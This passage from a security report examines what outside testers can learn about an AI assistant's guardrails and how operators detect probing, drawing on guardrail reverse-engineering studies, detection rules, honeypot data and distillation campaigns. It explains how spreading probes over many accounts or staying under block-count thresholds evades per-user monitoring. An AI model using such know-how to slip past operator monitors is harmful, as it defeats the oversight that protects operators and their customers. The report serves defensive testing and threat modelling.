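In the example of 100 services, such a rule might keep 42 of the 48 correct names, 4 of the 12 wrong names for listed models and 8 of the 40 wrong names for unlisted models. The tester would then report 54 names, 78 per cent of them correct, but would discard six correct names.

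The rule can also discard useful information. The 27 candidates include three of Google's Gemma models. If a service used a fourth Gemma model, all three might score similarly well, and the small margin would lead the tester to report "none of these" even though the model family was fairly clear. Reporting the top few candidates along with the decision preserves that information.

The open-set version of LLMmap, by Pasquini and colleagues, turns a service's answers into a list of numbers and finds the nearest entry in a database of known models. Someone can add a new model to the database without retraining the classifier, as users of network scanners do for new operating systems. The researchers suggest that the distance to the nearest entry may also reveal a model that isn't in the database.

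AP-Test scores each of its four candidate guardrails separately, so it can show that none of them matches. The system could then have a proprietary guardrail, a rule-based filter or no guardrail at all. All refusals would come from the model only if there were no guardrail, and a tester would need the detection method described earlier to check whether there is one.

A longer list helps only if it includes the product being tested. AdaptPrint's list of 27 models includes none from Anthropic, so the method cannot correctly name the model behind an assistant built on Claude. A tester at the bank should write "closest match among these 27 models" and attach the dated list. The bank's engineers know which model they rent and can check whether it is on the list.

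## What cannot be recovered without internal access

Some gaps in a tester's profile of a system remain however many probes the tester sends, because the replies don't contain the missing information. The tester can fix other gaps, such as a list of candidate models that is too short, by adding to the list.

### When two systems give the same replies

Suppose the bank has two versions of its assistant. In version A, a guardrail blocks questions about fraud rules and the service imitates the model's refusals. It sends a stored refusal that the model really gave to a similar question, after waiting as long as the model usually takes. Version B has no guardrail, and the model itself declines the same questions. Suppose also that the imitation is perfect, so that for every message and conversation history, the two versions give the same replies, including status codes, headers and arrival times,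 with the same probabilities.

No set of probes can then show which version is running. The tester chooses the first probe before receiving anything, so the choice is the same for both versions, and each possible reply is equally likely in both. The second probe can depend only on the first reply, so its probabilities are the same too, and so on for as long as the test lasts. Whatever rule the tester uses to reach a verdict, the verdict will be "guardrail" with the same probability, q, for both versions. If the two versions are equally likely, the tester is right with probability

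½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½,

which is no better than tossing a coin.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a more general form of this result, which is standard in statistics. It uses the total variation distance, TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems assign to any set of visible results. TV is 0 if the systems look identical and 1 if a single observation always tells them apart. When both systems are equally likely, the best possible test is wrong with probability

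(1 − TV) / 2.

Even a slight flaw in the imitation will eventually expose the guardrail. If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.01 for each probe and the replies are independent, the best test has at least a 0.99^m / 2 probability of error after m probes. This minimum is 33 per cent after the 40 prompts of Hackett and Garraghan's detection method, and 2.5 per cent after 300. The actual error could be much higher.

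Making version A imitate version B perfectly would be hard. If a customer asks the assistant to explain its last refusal, the model in version B can do so because the conversation contains the question and its reply. The model in version A never received the blocked question, so the bank would have to add it to the conversation record afterwards, which would pass the blocked text to the model.

The argument therefore doesn't predict how often testers fail in practice. Hackett and Garraghan's method found the guardrail in all 162 configurations, so each of their six blocking patterns must have left some visible difference. But a tester who finds no difference can't conclude that there is no guardrail, because a guardrail that leaves no visible difference would give the same result. The bank can find out by checking its own configuration.

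A guardrail can also seem absent because it acts only on a rare subject. If a fraction ε of the tester's probes would trigger it, the number of independent probes needed to trigger it at least once with probability 1 − η is

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

A tester needs about 3,000 probes for a 95 per cent chance of finding a rule that one probe in 1,000 would trigger. Srivastava also shows that choosing each probe in light of earlier replies doesn't help if the triggers are scattered without any pattern. In that case, 40 probes have at most a 4 per cent chance of finding one. Real rules do have a pattern, so a tester who knows that banks worry about fraud will find a fraud rule much sooner.

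### How one layer hides another

Even a tester who recognises every block can't tell how the model would have answered the blocked messages, because it never received them.

Suppose a tester sends the bank's assistant 100 questions about fraud controls. The input guardrail blocks 80, and the model refuses 5 of the remaining 20. On its own, the model might have refused none of the 80 or all of them, so its refusal rate for the full set could be anything from 5 to 85 per cent. With n probes, B blocks and M model refusals, the range is

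M / n ≤ the model's own refusal rate ≤ (M + B) / n.

The width of the range is B / n, the block rate, so sending more probes of the same kind doesn't narrow it. The 25 per cent refusal rate among the 20 questions that passed is probably too low an estimate for all 100, since the guardrail is likely to have removed the most obviously harmful questions, which the model would also be most likely to refuse.

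The range can be so wide that it is almost useless. In the test in *0%, 45%, or 99%* where WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 prompts, the model refused about one of the other two, so its own refusal rate could be anywhere between 1 and 99 per cent.

A model's refusals hide an output guardrail in much the same way. If the bank's model declines every question about fraud, the output guardrail receives only refusals and passes them all. The tester would see the same replies if there were no output guardrail, and can detect it only when it blocks something the model writes.

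A refusal can hide the tool permissions too. If the assistant declines to look up another customer's transfer, the tester doesn't learn whether the payments system would have allowed it. The bank should check that permission directly, because a replacement model might attempt the lookup.

Timing sometimes helps. An outsider could easily recognise an input block from the slow guardrail that Koutidis and colleagues built, because it arrives many times sooner than an answer. An output block would be harder to distinguish from a model refusal that passes the output check, because the service makes the same three language-model calls in both cases and both would be slow.

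The tester also can't tell whether a refusal came from the bank's instructions or the developer's training. The bank can remove its instructions in a test copy and repeat the request, but an outsider always sees the combined effect.

### Layers that leave little or no trace

A tester sees a guardrail's decisions but not the scores behind them. Suppose the bank's classifier gives each message a fraud score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.7. If the supplier changed the software to square every score and block anything above 0.49, every decision would stay the same. Probing can therefore show which messages the guardrail blocks but can't recover the threshold or show how close a permitted message came to it.

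Some checks never block anything themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic developed to protect its Claude models. In one design, a small classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10 per cent to a more accurate one, and only the second can cause a refusal. The researchers set the second classifier's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In 1,000 ordinary exchanges, about 100 would get a second check and roughly one would end in a refusal. In the other 99 or so, users would receive normal answers and no sign that the first classifier had flagged the exchange.

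In Anthropic's later design, the first check is a simple calculation on the model's activations, the numbers the model already computes while processing text. Researchers call this a linear probe, which is unrelated to the probes a tester sends. It adds almost no computation, so there is practically no delay to measure. Like a guardrail, it can help trigger a block, but it works from inside the model, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits Google staff with adding such probes to production versions of Gemini. An outsider who sees a refusal from a system like this may be unable to tell whether a probe or the model's training caused it.

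Testers cannot detect policies in shadow mode from a system's replies, and the same is true of rules in the monitoring mode of API7's gateway. Uber uses *Persona Guardrail* to keep each of its AI agents to its intended job. Every new policy starts in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic. Engineers compare its decisions with those of the active policy, then enforce it on a limited scale before full release. A tester who probes during the shadow stage learns only about the old policy. During the limited release, two test accounts might get different results.

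Anthropic's researchers also ran their final system in shadow mode on production traffic, where it flagged 0.05 per cent of it. Users would not have seen any of those flags.

An active guardrail can be hard to detect too, if it is fast and the tester's messages don't trigger it. In Uber's load tests, the median guardrail call took between 19 and 25 milliseconds, excluding network and application time. Two calls, one for the input and one for the output, would add about 50 milliseconds to a reply that may take several seconds. An outsider can't collect replies without the guardrail for comparison. Even a tester who could would need about 6,300 replies with it and 6,300 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, if reply times had a standard deviation of one second.

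An outside tester can't detect monitoring until it leads to action. Uber's system logs the decision, policy version and response time for every interaction, and developers or security analysts periodically review its mistakes. Even if the bank closed the tester's account after three days of probing, the tester wouldn't know whether an automatic rule or an analyst closed it, which message was responsible, or whether the cause was an unrelated payment.

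An account that stays open is also weak evidence. If the bank's analysts read a random 1 per cent of conversations, there is a 67 per cent chance that they read none of the tester's 40.

Uber's researchers also tested how much an attacker would gain from hidden information. They gave automated attackers one of three levels of knowledge: the general architecture, the guardrail's exact model and prompt structure, or the full text of the lists of permitted requests. The lists helped most. Knowing the exact model gave no further advantage to attackers who already knew there was a guardrail. Even against the most capable attacker with the lists, the guardrail blocked more than 85 per cent of attacks.

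These results may understate the risk, because the attacker models declined to write 17 to 71 per cent of first-turn attacks. The results still suggest that, for a guardrail like Uber's, identifying the product matters less than knowing the operator's policy. A tester can infer parts of that policy from blocked and permitted messages, but can't read its wording or find rules that no probe has triggered.

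### Profiles go out of date

A profile describes the system on the day of the test. Uber distributes guardrail policies as configuration, so its staff can change what an agent will accept without releasing new software. The guardrail's model and error message could stay the same while its decisions change.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give an unusually detailed record of such changes. They describe a guardrail sold by Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. When staff confirm that the guardrail is failing on some kind of message, an automated system generates new examples and retrains it, which takes 16 to 24 hours. The researchers follow the guardrail from version v0 to v6. On two of the subjects they studied, the difference was large:

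| Messages tested | Version | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| About gambling | v0 | 43% | 18% |
| About gambling | v4 | 99% | 1.5% |
| Framed as role-play | v0 | 97% | 67% |
| Framed as role-play | v5 | 98% | 1.7% |

A tester who profiled v0 would have reported that the guardrail missed most harmful messages about gambling and blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play. Both findings would have been wrong by v5. Repeating a general safety test might not have revealed the changes, because the guardrail's F1 scores on six general benchmarks changed by at most about 3 points between v0 and v6.

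The evidence that the guardrail changed repeatedly is good, though it comes from a team that includes Sangfor staff. It is less certain that customers used exactly the versions in the table. Ming and colleagues give a deployment date only for v0, which went live on 30 March 2026. They say that each later version returned to production, and the published scores for v1 to v6 all meet their release rule, which requires an F1 of at least 95 per cent on the new problem and no drop of more than 5 points on earlier ones. But the six problems behind these versions are examples from a set of 15, of which the system solved 14 between April and June, so customers probably received more than six updates.

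If Sangfor released each of the fourteen updates separately, there would be one every four or five days over the two months. A two-week test would then span about three updates, so its first and last results would describe different guardrails. Each round also trains a new model from the same starting point instead of adjusting the previous version. This could remove the small, distinctive mistakes that AP-Test uses to identify a guardrail, although Ming and colleagues didn't test that.

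Probing might itself cause an update. Sangfor's system groups conversations that differ from its training data and refers a group to staff once it contains 30 conversations. A tester who sent many similar probes could reach that number, and staff might then use the probes as examples for the next version.

The operator can read the policy or version number in its own records, but an outsider can only repeat some of the first probes at the end of the test. Matching replies would show only that the guardrail still treats those messages the same way.

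### A claim to have copied three guardrails

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest published claim that outsiders can recover a guardrail's rules. The attack aims to build a local copy that makes the same decisions as the guardrails in three commercial systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The paper reports a rule matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees. If that rate meant the copy made the same blocking decisions more than 92 per cent of the time, a fraudster could cheaply rehearse against a copy of the bank's guardrail without the bank noticing.

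Yao and colleagues calculated the 0.92 figure from a single-choice questionnaire about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. A copy could give the same answers as ChatGPT on ethics and still block different messages. Some agreement is likely even without copying, because language models are trained on much of the same text. Comparing the copies' scores with that of Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were trained from, would show how much they had learned, but the rule-matching results cover only the trained copies.

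Yao and colleagues also compared how toxic the replies were, which is closer to the behaviour a guardrail controls. They sent jailbreak and prompt-injection test sets to each commercial system and to its copy. These are the scores from Llama Guard, where lower means safer:

| System | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, copy | Injection, original | Injection, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
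| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as the original. On prompt injection, the copies scored closer to the originals, and were slightly safer than them when GPT-4o did the scoring. Two systems can have similar average scores and still refuse different prompts.

The copies also distinguished malicious from benign prompts with 84 to 90 per cent accuracy. This seems to measure how well they matched the labels in the test sets. A competent classifier could score well on those labels without copying a guardrail.

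The study also did not separate the guardrail from the model. In its formal description, the model writes an answer and the guardrail turns it into an acceptable one, but the researchers saw only the final text and attributed the whole result to the guardrail. Because their definition of guardrails includes safety training inside the model, they can reasonably say that they imitated part of each system's overall behaviour, but not how much of it came from a separate component. If ChatGPT's model had given the same replies without a separate guardrail, the copy and its scores would have been the same.

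A better test would use a system whose operator shares the guardrail's log, and compare the copy's decisions with the guardrail's, message by message. It would also need to report agreement on blocked and permitted messages separately, because a copy that permits everything would agree 95 per cent of the time with a guardrail that permits 95 per cent of messages.

The study suggests that an outsider can cheaply build a rough stand-in for a whole system. A tester might use one to decide which subjects to probe, but would have to check every finding against the live service.

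### What a tester can expect to recover

The table applies to a tester with black-box access to a service like the bank's assistant.

| Fact about the system | Recoverable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the tested messages it refuses | Yes | The tester sees each refusal, though the result may change after an update. |
| That it has a guardrail | Yes, if blocks look different | A block signature is positive evidence of a guardrail. |
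| Which subjects the guardrail blocks | Partly | Probes reveal only the subjects that the tester tries. |
| Whether a block came from the input or output guardrail | Partly | Error codes or timing may show this, but the service can hide both. |
| Guard share | Partly | The estimate depends on how often the signature is wrong. |
| Guardrail product | Partly | The method of Yang and colleagues needs a copy of the candidate and also matches guardrails derived from it. |
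| Underlying model | Partly | The method of Li and colleagues can name only models on the tester's list. |
| Whether the assistant retrieves documents | Partly | Tools or long instructions can produce similar answers. |
| That it has no guardrail | No | A guardrail that imitates the model, or acts only on untested subjects, gives the same results. |
| How the model would answer a blocked message | No | The model never receives the message, so the tester can calculate only a range for its refusal rate. |
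| Whether instructions or training caused a model refusal | Rarely | The tester can't remove the bank's instructions. |
| Threshold | No | Different scores and thresholds can produce identical decisions. |
| Policies in shadow mode | No | They don't affect replies. |
| Monitoring and human review | No, unless the operator acts | They take place after the reply, and a suspended account doesn't reveal the cause. |
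| Behaviour after the test | No | The operator can change the policy or retrain the guardrail at any time. |

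## How operators detect and obstruct probing

The bank can see every probe, even though the tester can't see the bank's monitoring. For each message, the bank's log can record the account, the time, the text and the guardrail's verdict, so the bank doesn't have to infer from a reply's wording whether a message was blocked, as the tester does. The bank's main difficulty is distinguishing a tester or a fraudster from the thousands of honest customers in the same log.

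### Signs of probing in a log

The most obvious sign is a run of blocks from one account. Most customers who are blocked probably rephrase the question once or twice and then phone the bank, but someone studying the guardrail continues because each block provides information about it. Hackett and Garraghan's detection procedure uses 40 prompts, 30 of them suspect, so a guardrail that blocks 80 per cent of the suspect prompts would record 24 blocks in one run.

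Near-duplicate requests are another sign of probing. A tester trying to learn what caused a block may change a few words and resend the message, which leaves groups of messages with mostly the same wording. If blocks and answers alternate within such a group, the sender may be looking for the guardrail's boundary. Alternation means little when the messages are unrelated, since any customer who asks several questions may have one blocked.

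Other methods leave fainter or misleading traces. Li and colleagues' method identifies a model with only six ordinary-looking messages. AP-Test identifies guardrails by sending texts that one particular guardrail wrongly flags as unsafe. An analyst who read 45 such blocks could easily attribute them to a faulty guardrail.

### A published rule for counting blocks

Elastic, which sells software for searching and analysing logs, publishes detection rules that its customers can install. One of them, *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, works with guardrails on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that rents out AI models. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the past hour's logs for blocks that the content filter made with high confidence in six categories (hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks). It raises an alert for each user with more than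 five.

The 24 blocks above would trigger the rule if they occurred within an hour and belonged to those categories. A bank that had added its own fraud category would also need to add that category to the rule. Otherwise, the rule would not count questions about fraud controls, however many there were.

Random mistakes by the guardrail are unlikely to cause a false alarm. If it wrongly blocks 1 per cent of messages, a customer who sends 20 has less than a one in ten million chance of being blocked six times. But a guardrail's mistakes tend to cluster on certain subjects. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests that looked suspicious. At that rate, a customer who sent eight such messages, perhaps quoting a scammer's threats to her, would have a 75 per cent chance of being blocked at least six times.

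The way the query counts matches can cause more false alarms. It splits a message that matches several categories into one row per category and counts the rows, so two abusive messages that each match three categories are enough for an alert. It splits the confidence values in the same way, so a low-confidence match can count as a high-confidence one if another category in the same message scored high.

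The definition of a user also matters. Elastic instructs analysts to check the user's role in the cloud environment, which suggests that a user is whoever calls Bedrock. For the bank's assistant, that may be the bank's own server. Six blocked requests from six different customers would then look like repeated violations by one user, unless the bank passed its customers' identities into the log.

Elastic advises analysts to read the account's prompts and responses from the past 24 hours, look for other alerts from the past 48 hours, and check that the user isn't testing a new model or guardrail policy. A related rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024), raises an alert at the second violation. The rule lists users' misunderstandings and overly strict policies as causes of false positives.

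Even an accurate detection rule produces mostly false alarms when probing is rare. Suppose 50,000 customers use the assistant in a day and ten of them are probing it. A rule that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one honest customer in 1,000 produces 59 alerts, of which 50 are false. Such an alert justifies reading the conversation, but not automatically closing the account.

### Probing in the wild

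The best public records of real probing come from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers put online to record attacks. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, by the security company GreyNoise, describes 91,403 sessions on the company's honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Starting on 28 December, two IP addresses produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days and tried more than 73 model endpoints, the addresses software uses to reach a model.

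The senders used harmless messages, writing "hi" 32,716 times and asking only for the number of states in the United States 27,778 times. GreyNoise thinks they wanted to learn, without setting off an alert, which model answered. No sensible content filter would block these messages, so Elastic's rule would have counted none of them. GreyNoise recommends watching for rapid requests to many endpoints and for the known questions.

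Researchers disagree about the campaign's purpose. GreyNoise attributes it to a professional attacker compiling a list of targets, partly because both addresses had long been used to exploit software flaws. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) reports that Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, saw the same question about states and thought the scanners mainly wanted models to use for free.

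There is evidence of a market for access to exposed AI systems. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 sessions on its honeypots in December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar describes a supply chain in which one group scans for exposed systems, another tests them, and a marketplace resells the access. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* found attackers first identifying the model behind a server, which Wiz says lets them choose whether to steal its credentials, use its paid capacity or move on.

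These counts need to be interpreted carefully. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bounty hunters probably ran a second campaign in its data. Honeypots also attract people looking for badly secured servers, who may behave differently from someone with an account at the bank. The attackers in these reports were trying to find and identify models, not to learn what a guardrail blocks.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, offers a closer parallel. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse several Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. According to the agencies, the companies evaluate the quality of the answers to detect defensive countermeasures, which is a form of reconnaissance. The agencies do not say how often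 this happens.

### Many accounts, few messages each

Elastic's rule counts blocks per user, so 40 probes from 40 accounts would produce at most one block per account. Distillation campaigns show that large operations spread their traffic across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, or roughly 670 per account.

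Traffic per account can be even lower. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a later accusation that one of the three, Moonshot AI, used 5,380 accounts and relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. That averages between five and six requests per account per day, which a single customer could easily exceed. These figures are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors. The laboratories did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

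An account may not correspond to one person or group. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) describes relay servers that pool accounts and give many customers access through them, so that the model's provider sees only the relay. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

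Counting by internet address has the same weakness. In Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026), GreyNoise traces a search for passwords to 824 addresses in 795 networks. The addresses all shared one fingerprint, a set of technical details about the software sending the requests. Anthropic also linked accounts by shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But honest users share features too. Thousands of the bank's customers run the same app on the same phone model, so an operator needs to find several unusual features in common before treating accounts as a group.

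The bank could instead count blocks across all its customers. If it normally records about 50 blocks a day on fraud questions, with random variation of about 7 (the square root of 50), 40 probes would stand out. At 2,000 blocks a day, the same 40 probes would fall within the normal variation of about 45. A larger service therefore needs evidence about how the requests relate to each other as well as how many there are.

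### The SwarmReconGuard experiment

Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, tested whether an operator can detect a coordinated group when each member makes only a few valid requests. They built an imitation of a city's online service, containing no AI model, on an isolated network. A visitor could discover which ticket numbers existed, how many permits began with a given pair of characters, and diagnostic details the service needlessly disclosed.

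The detectors received each request's time, sender identity, status code, reply size and the part of the service involved, all of which such a service could log. They did not receive the senders' plans or messages to one another. The researchers scripted four kinds of harmless traffic and seven kinds of attack, with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 identities making three requests each. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 440 runs and 3,666,300 requests.

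One detector used a likelihood ratio. For each group of up to 64 requests, it calculated features x, such as how widely the requests ranged over the service, and compared how well known attacks and harmless traffic explained them:

Λ = log p(x | attack) − log p(x | harmless).

A positive Λ favours an attack. A second detector, called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), added up a version of this evidence that allowed for the amount of traffic:

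C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + Λ_t).

If every group gives Λ = 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5, the running total reaches the threshold at the tenth group, even though no single group comes close. Harmless traffic should mostly give negative values, which pull the total back towards zero.

The researchers set the thresholds by recording 299 harmless runs, taking the highest score from each, and choosing the third largest of those scores. If a new harmless run resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the ranking, so it has a 3 in 300 chance of exceeding the chosen score.

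| Detector | Two known kinds of attack (80 runs) | Five new kinds of attack (200 runs) | False alarms (160 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula with six features | 94% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 1.3% |
| Hybrid CUSUM, which adds up three combined signals | 49% | 21.5% | 0.6% |

The likelihood ratio perfectly detected the kinds of attack it had learned but was almost useless on others. CUSUM did better on new attacks but still missed about four in five. There were no false alarms in 160 runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.9 per cent.

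Hybrid CUSUM detected 86 per cent of attacks by groups of 10,000 identities, 31 per cent of those by groups of 1,000, and none by groups of 100 or 10. The published totals imply that ordinary CUSUM also detected none by groups of 10. The 10 identities made 30 requests in total, close to the 40 prompts needed to look for a guardrail. The methods that were best at detecting new attacks therefore failed at the scale most relevant to profiling a guardrail.

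Features meant to capture how the identities divided up the work did not help. When Tavakkoli and colleagues removed these features from a version of the hybrid without a running total, detection rose from 8 to 29 per cent. They report this as a failure of their particular features, and other ways of linking accounts may work better.

The laboratory service differs from the bank's assistant in ways that affect these results. City tickets are numbered, so software can measure how much of the range a group has covered. Conversations aren't numbered, so the bank would first have to sort messages by subject, with some errors. The city service also became overloaded with 1,000 or more identities, and the slowest 5 per cent of replies then took about three seconds or longer.

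Each run in the study also had a clear beginning and end, whereas live traffic is continuous. If the bank examined its traffic in one-hour stretches and CUSUM's false-alarm rate carried over, it would get about 110 false alarms a year. If one new kind of attack appeared each month, it would catch two or three of the year's twelve. Tavakkoli and colleagues do not claim that their detectors are ready for production, and they say the most important next test is on a second, independently built service.

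### Measures that obstruct probing

According to the same study, no detector can distinguish attackers whose visible behaviour exactly matches that of honest users. Operators can therefore also try to make each probe less informative or harder to carry out. Tavakkoli and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking suspicious users for further proof, returning less information, and limiting how much the service discloses in total.

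**Uniform refusals.** The bank can return the same sentence and status code whether a guardrail blocks a request or the model refuses it. Matching the status codes is not enough to hide a guardrail, because Hackett and Garraghan's full method also found the guardrails that HTTP details did not reveal.

Uniform responses also confuse honest users. The customer asking about her held transfer can't tell whether to rephrase the question, complain or give up, and a developer can't tell a block from a software fault. The bank could add a reference number for its support staff to look up, provided that users can't use the numbers to tell blocks from model refusals.

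**Padded timing.** A service can hold a fast block until a model's reply would normally arrive. In the slow system that Koutidis and colleagues built, this would turn a wait of half a second into one of 10 to 15 seconds, and would keep connections open for no other purpose. Adding a random delay to all replies is less effective. To detect an average difference of δ seconds in 80 per cent of attempts, a tester needs roughly

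n = 15.7σ² / δ²

replies in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the reply times. For a difference of two seconds, raising σ from one second to five increases n from about 4 to 98. That slows the tester down, but it also makes the service erratic for everyone. These numbers are calculations, and a live service might give different ones.

A rate limit of 100 messages a day would allow a 40-prompt run but would seriously hinder precise timing. Detecting a delay of 50 milliseconds requires 12,600 replies, 6,300 in each group, which would take 18 weeks to collect. A limit on blocked messages would restrict guardrail probing more directly, but it would most affect customers whose harmless questions look suspicious.

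Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites the company's own early evidence that a combination of new methods reduced the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists usage caps, account bans, charges for blocked queries and a two-stage classifier among these methods, so nobody can tell from the overall reduction how much the caps contributed.

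The Tribune reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue as a result. The safeguards may also affect honest users. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that customers may have to pay for such requests despite receiving no answer.

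A similar reduction would hinder profiling less, because profiling needs far fewer messages. One per cent of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation is 160,000, enough to run the 40-prompt procedure 4,000 times.

**Verified accounts.** Identity checks make it harder to spread probes across many accounts. The bank already checks its customers, so a tester who wanted 40 accounts would need 40 willing customers or 40 stolen logins. A public chatbot would have to add such checks and would lose users who can't or won't identify themselves. Anthropic announced tighter verification for educational, research and start-up accounts in February 2026, yet it later attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. The checks evidently didn't end the practice, though there might have been more traffic without them.

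Updating a guardrail makes an attacker's earlier profile of it less reliable, but the operator must test the new policy, and customers may be confused when questions that used to work fail. Sangfor can retrain its guardrail within a day, but Ming and colleagues measured its accuracy, not how much the changes hampered attackers. A determined group may adapt just as quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

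**Decoys and altered answers.** A honeypot produces few false alarms because honest customers have no reason to use it. The bank could apply the same idea inside its assistant by listing an invented internal document that no customer would ask for, then watching for requests for it. This is only a suggestion, and the bank would have to make sure the assistant never presented the document as real.

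NSA, CISA and FBI recommend the more aggressive measure of subtly altering responses when an operator suspects distillation. This would be a poor choice for the bank because a wrongly suspected customer might receive false information about her money. Unlike a blocked customer, she would have no sign that anything was wrong.

### Should the defences be secret?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the system. Only the key had to stay secret, and its users had to be able to change it easily. Security engineers have since extended Kerckhoffs's principle to other defences. For the bank, this means the guardrail should still work after a fraudster learns which product it is and how it operates.

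Uber's tests partly support this. Learning the guardrail's exact model did not help the attackers, but reading the lists of permitted requests did. Uber could apparently reveal the product safely, but it had some reason to keep the lists private.

The comparison with ciphers is limited because a guardrail has no key. Changing a cipher's key makes the old one useless for new messages, whereas a retrained guardrail will probably make many of the same decisions as before. Every reply also reveals a little about those decisions, so an operator can't keep them entirely secret while providing a service.

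Those who favour secrecy reply that it can be useful without being perfect. Suppose each probe has an independent 2 per cent chance of drawing an analyst's attention. A tester who needs 40 probes has a 55 per cent chance of being noticed. If the service hides its block signature and the tester needs 200 probes instead, the chance rises to 98 per cent. Adevărul reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, similarly considers it worthwhile to slow abuse down even though stopping it completely is very hard.

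This argument depends on monitoring. If nobody reads the logs, the extra 160 probes only take the tester some time. A tester with many accounts may lose only one of them to an alert. So a bank that hides its defences but can't detect probing only delays the tester, for an unknown length of time.

To find out how much its guardrail relies on secrecy, the bank can give a trusted tester the full design and see how many attacks still fail.

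## From reconnaissance to threat model and test plan

The bank has to decide how much a fraudster might know about its defences, however much it hides. That decision belongs in its threat model, which states who might attack, what they know, what they can do and what they want. A profile replaces some of the guesses in the threat model with evidence, which helps the tester decide what to focus on in the rest of the test.

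### How much the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the American standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists four goals for attacks on generative AI: disrupting the service, making it misbehave, obtaining restricted information, and getting round the owner's limits on its use. A fraudster who wants to know which amounts trigger the bank's checks is seeking restricted information.

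Capabilities are what the attacker can control. The fraudster can send queries, as any customer can. The fraudster may also control material that the model takes in while it runs, which NIST calls resource control. For example, anyone who sends a customer money can write the payment reference, and the assistant may read it when it looks up the transaction.

The taxonomy describes an attacker's knowledge as black-box, white-box or, for anything in between, grey-box. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Their definition of white-box attacks also includes adaptive attacks, for which the analyst explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defences.

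Their grey-box examples cover the model's architecture, parameters, training data and features, but not guardrails. The label is therefore too coarse for the bank. It would apply both to a fraudster who had read every guardrail rule and to one who knew only the model's architecture, although the first is far more dangerous. The bank should instead list what it assumes the fraudster knows about each layer.

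The list of what an unknown fraudster knows will always be an assumption, because nobody can measure it, but a profile sets a minimum. If a tester with a customer's account learns in two days which subjects the guardrail blocks, the bank should assume that a fraudster knows this too. It can't assume that a fraudster missed what the tester missed, because the fraudster might have searched for longer or talked to a former employee. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the bank would assume that the fraudster knows the whole design.

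### Microsoft's way of recording an attack

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the ontology that Microsoft's AI red team uses to record attacks. It has five parts:

- The *system* is the model or application under test.
- The *actor* is the person the team imitates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user.
- The *tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps needed to reproduce it. The team uses ATT&CK and ATLAS entries for these where it can.
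- The *weakness* is the vulnerability that makes the attack possible.
- The *impact* is the harm that follows.

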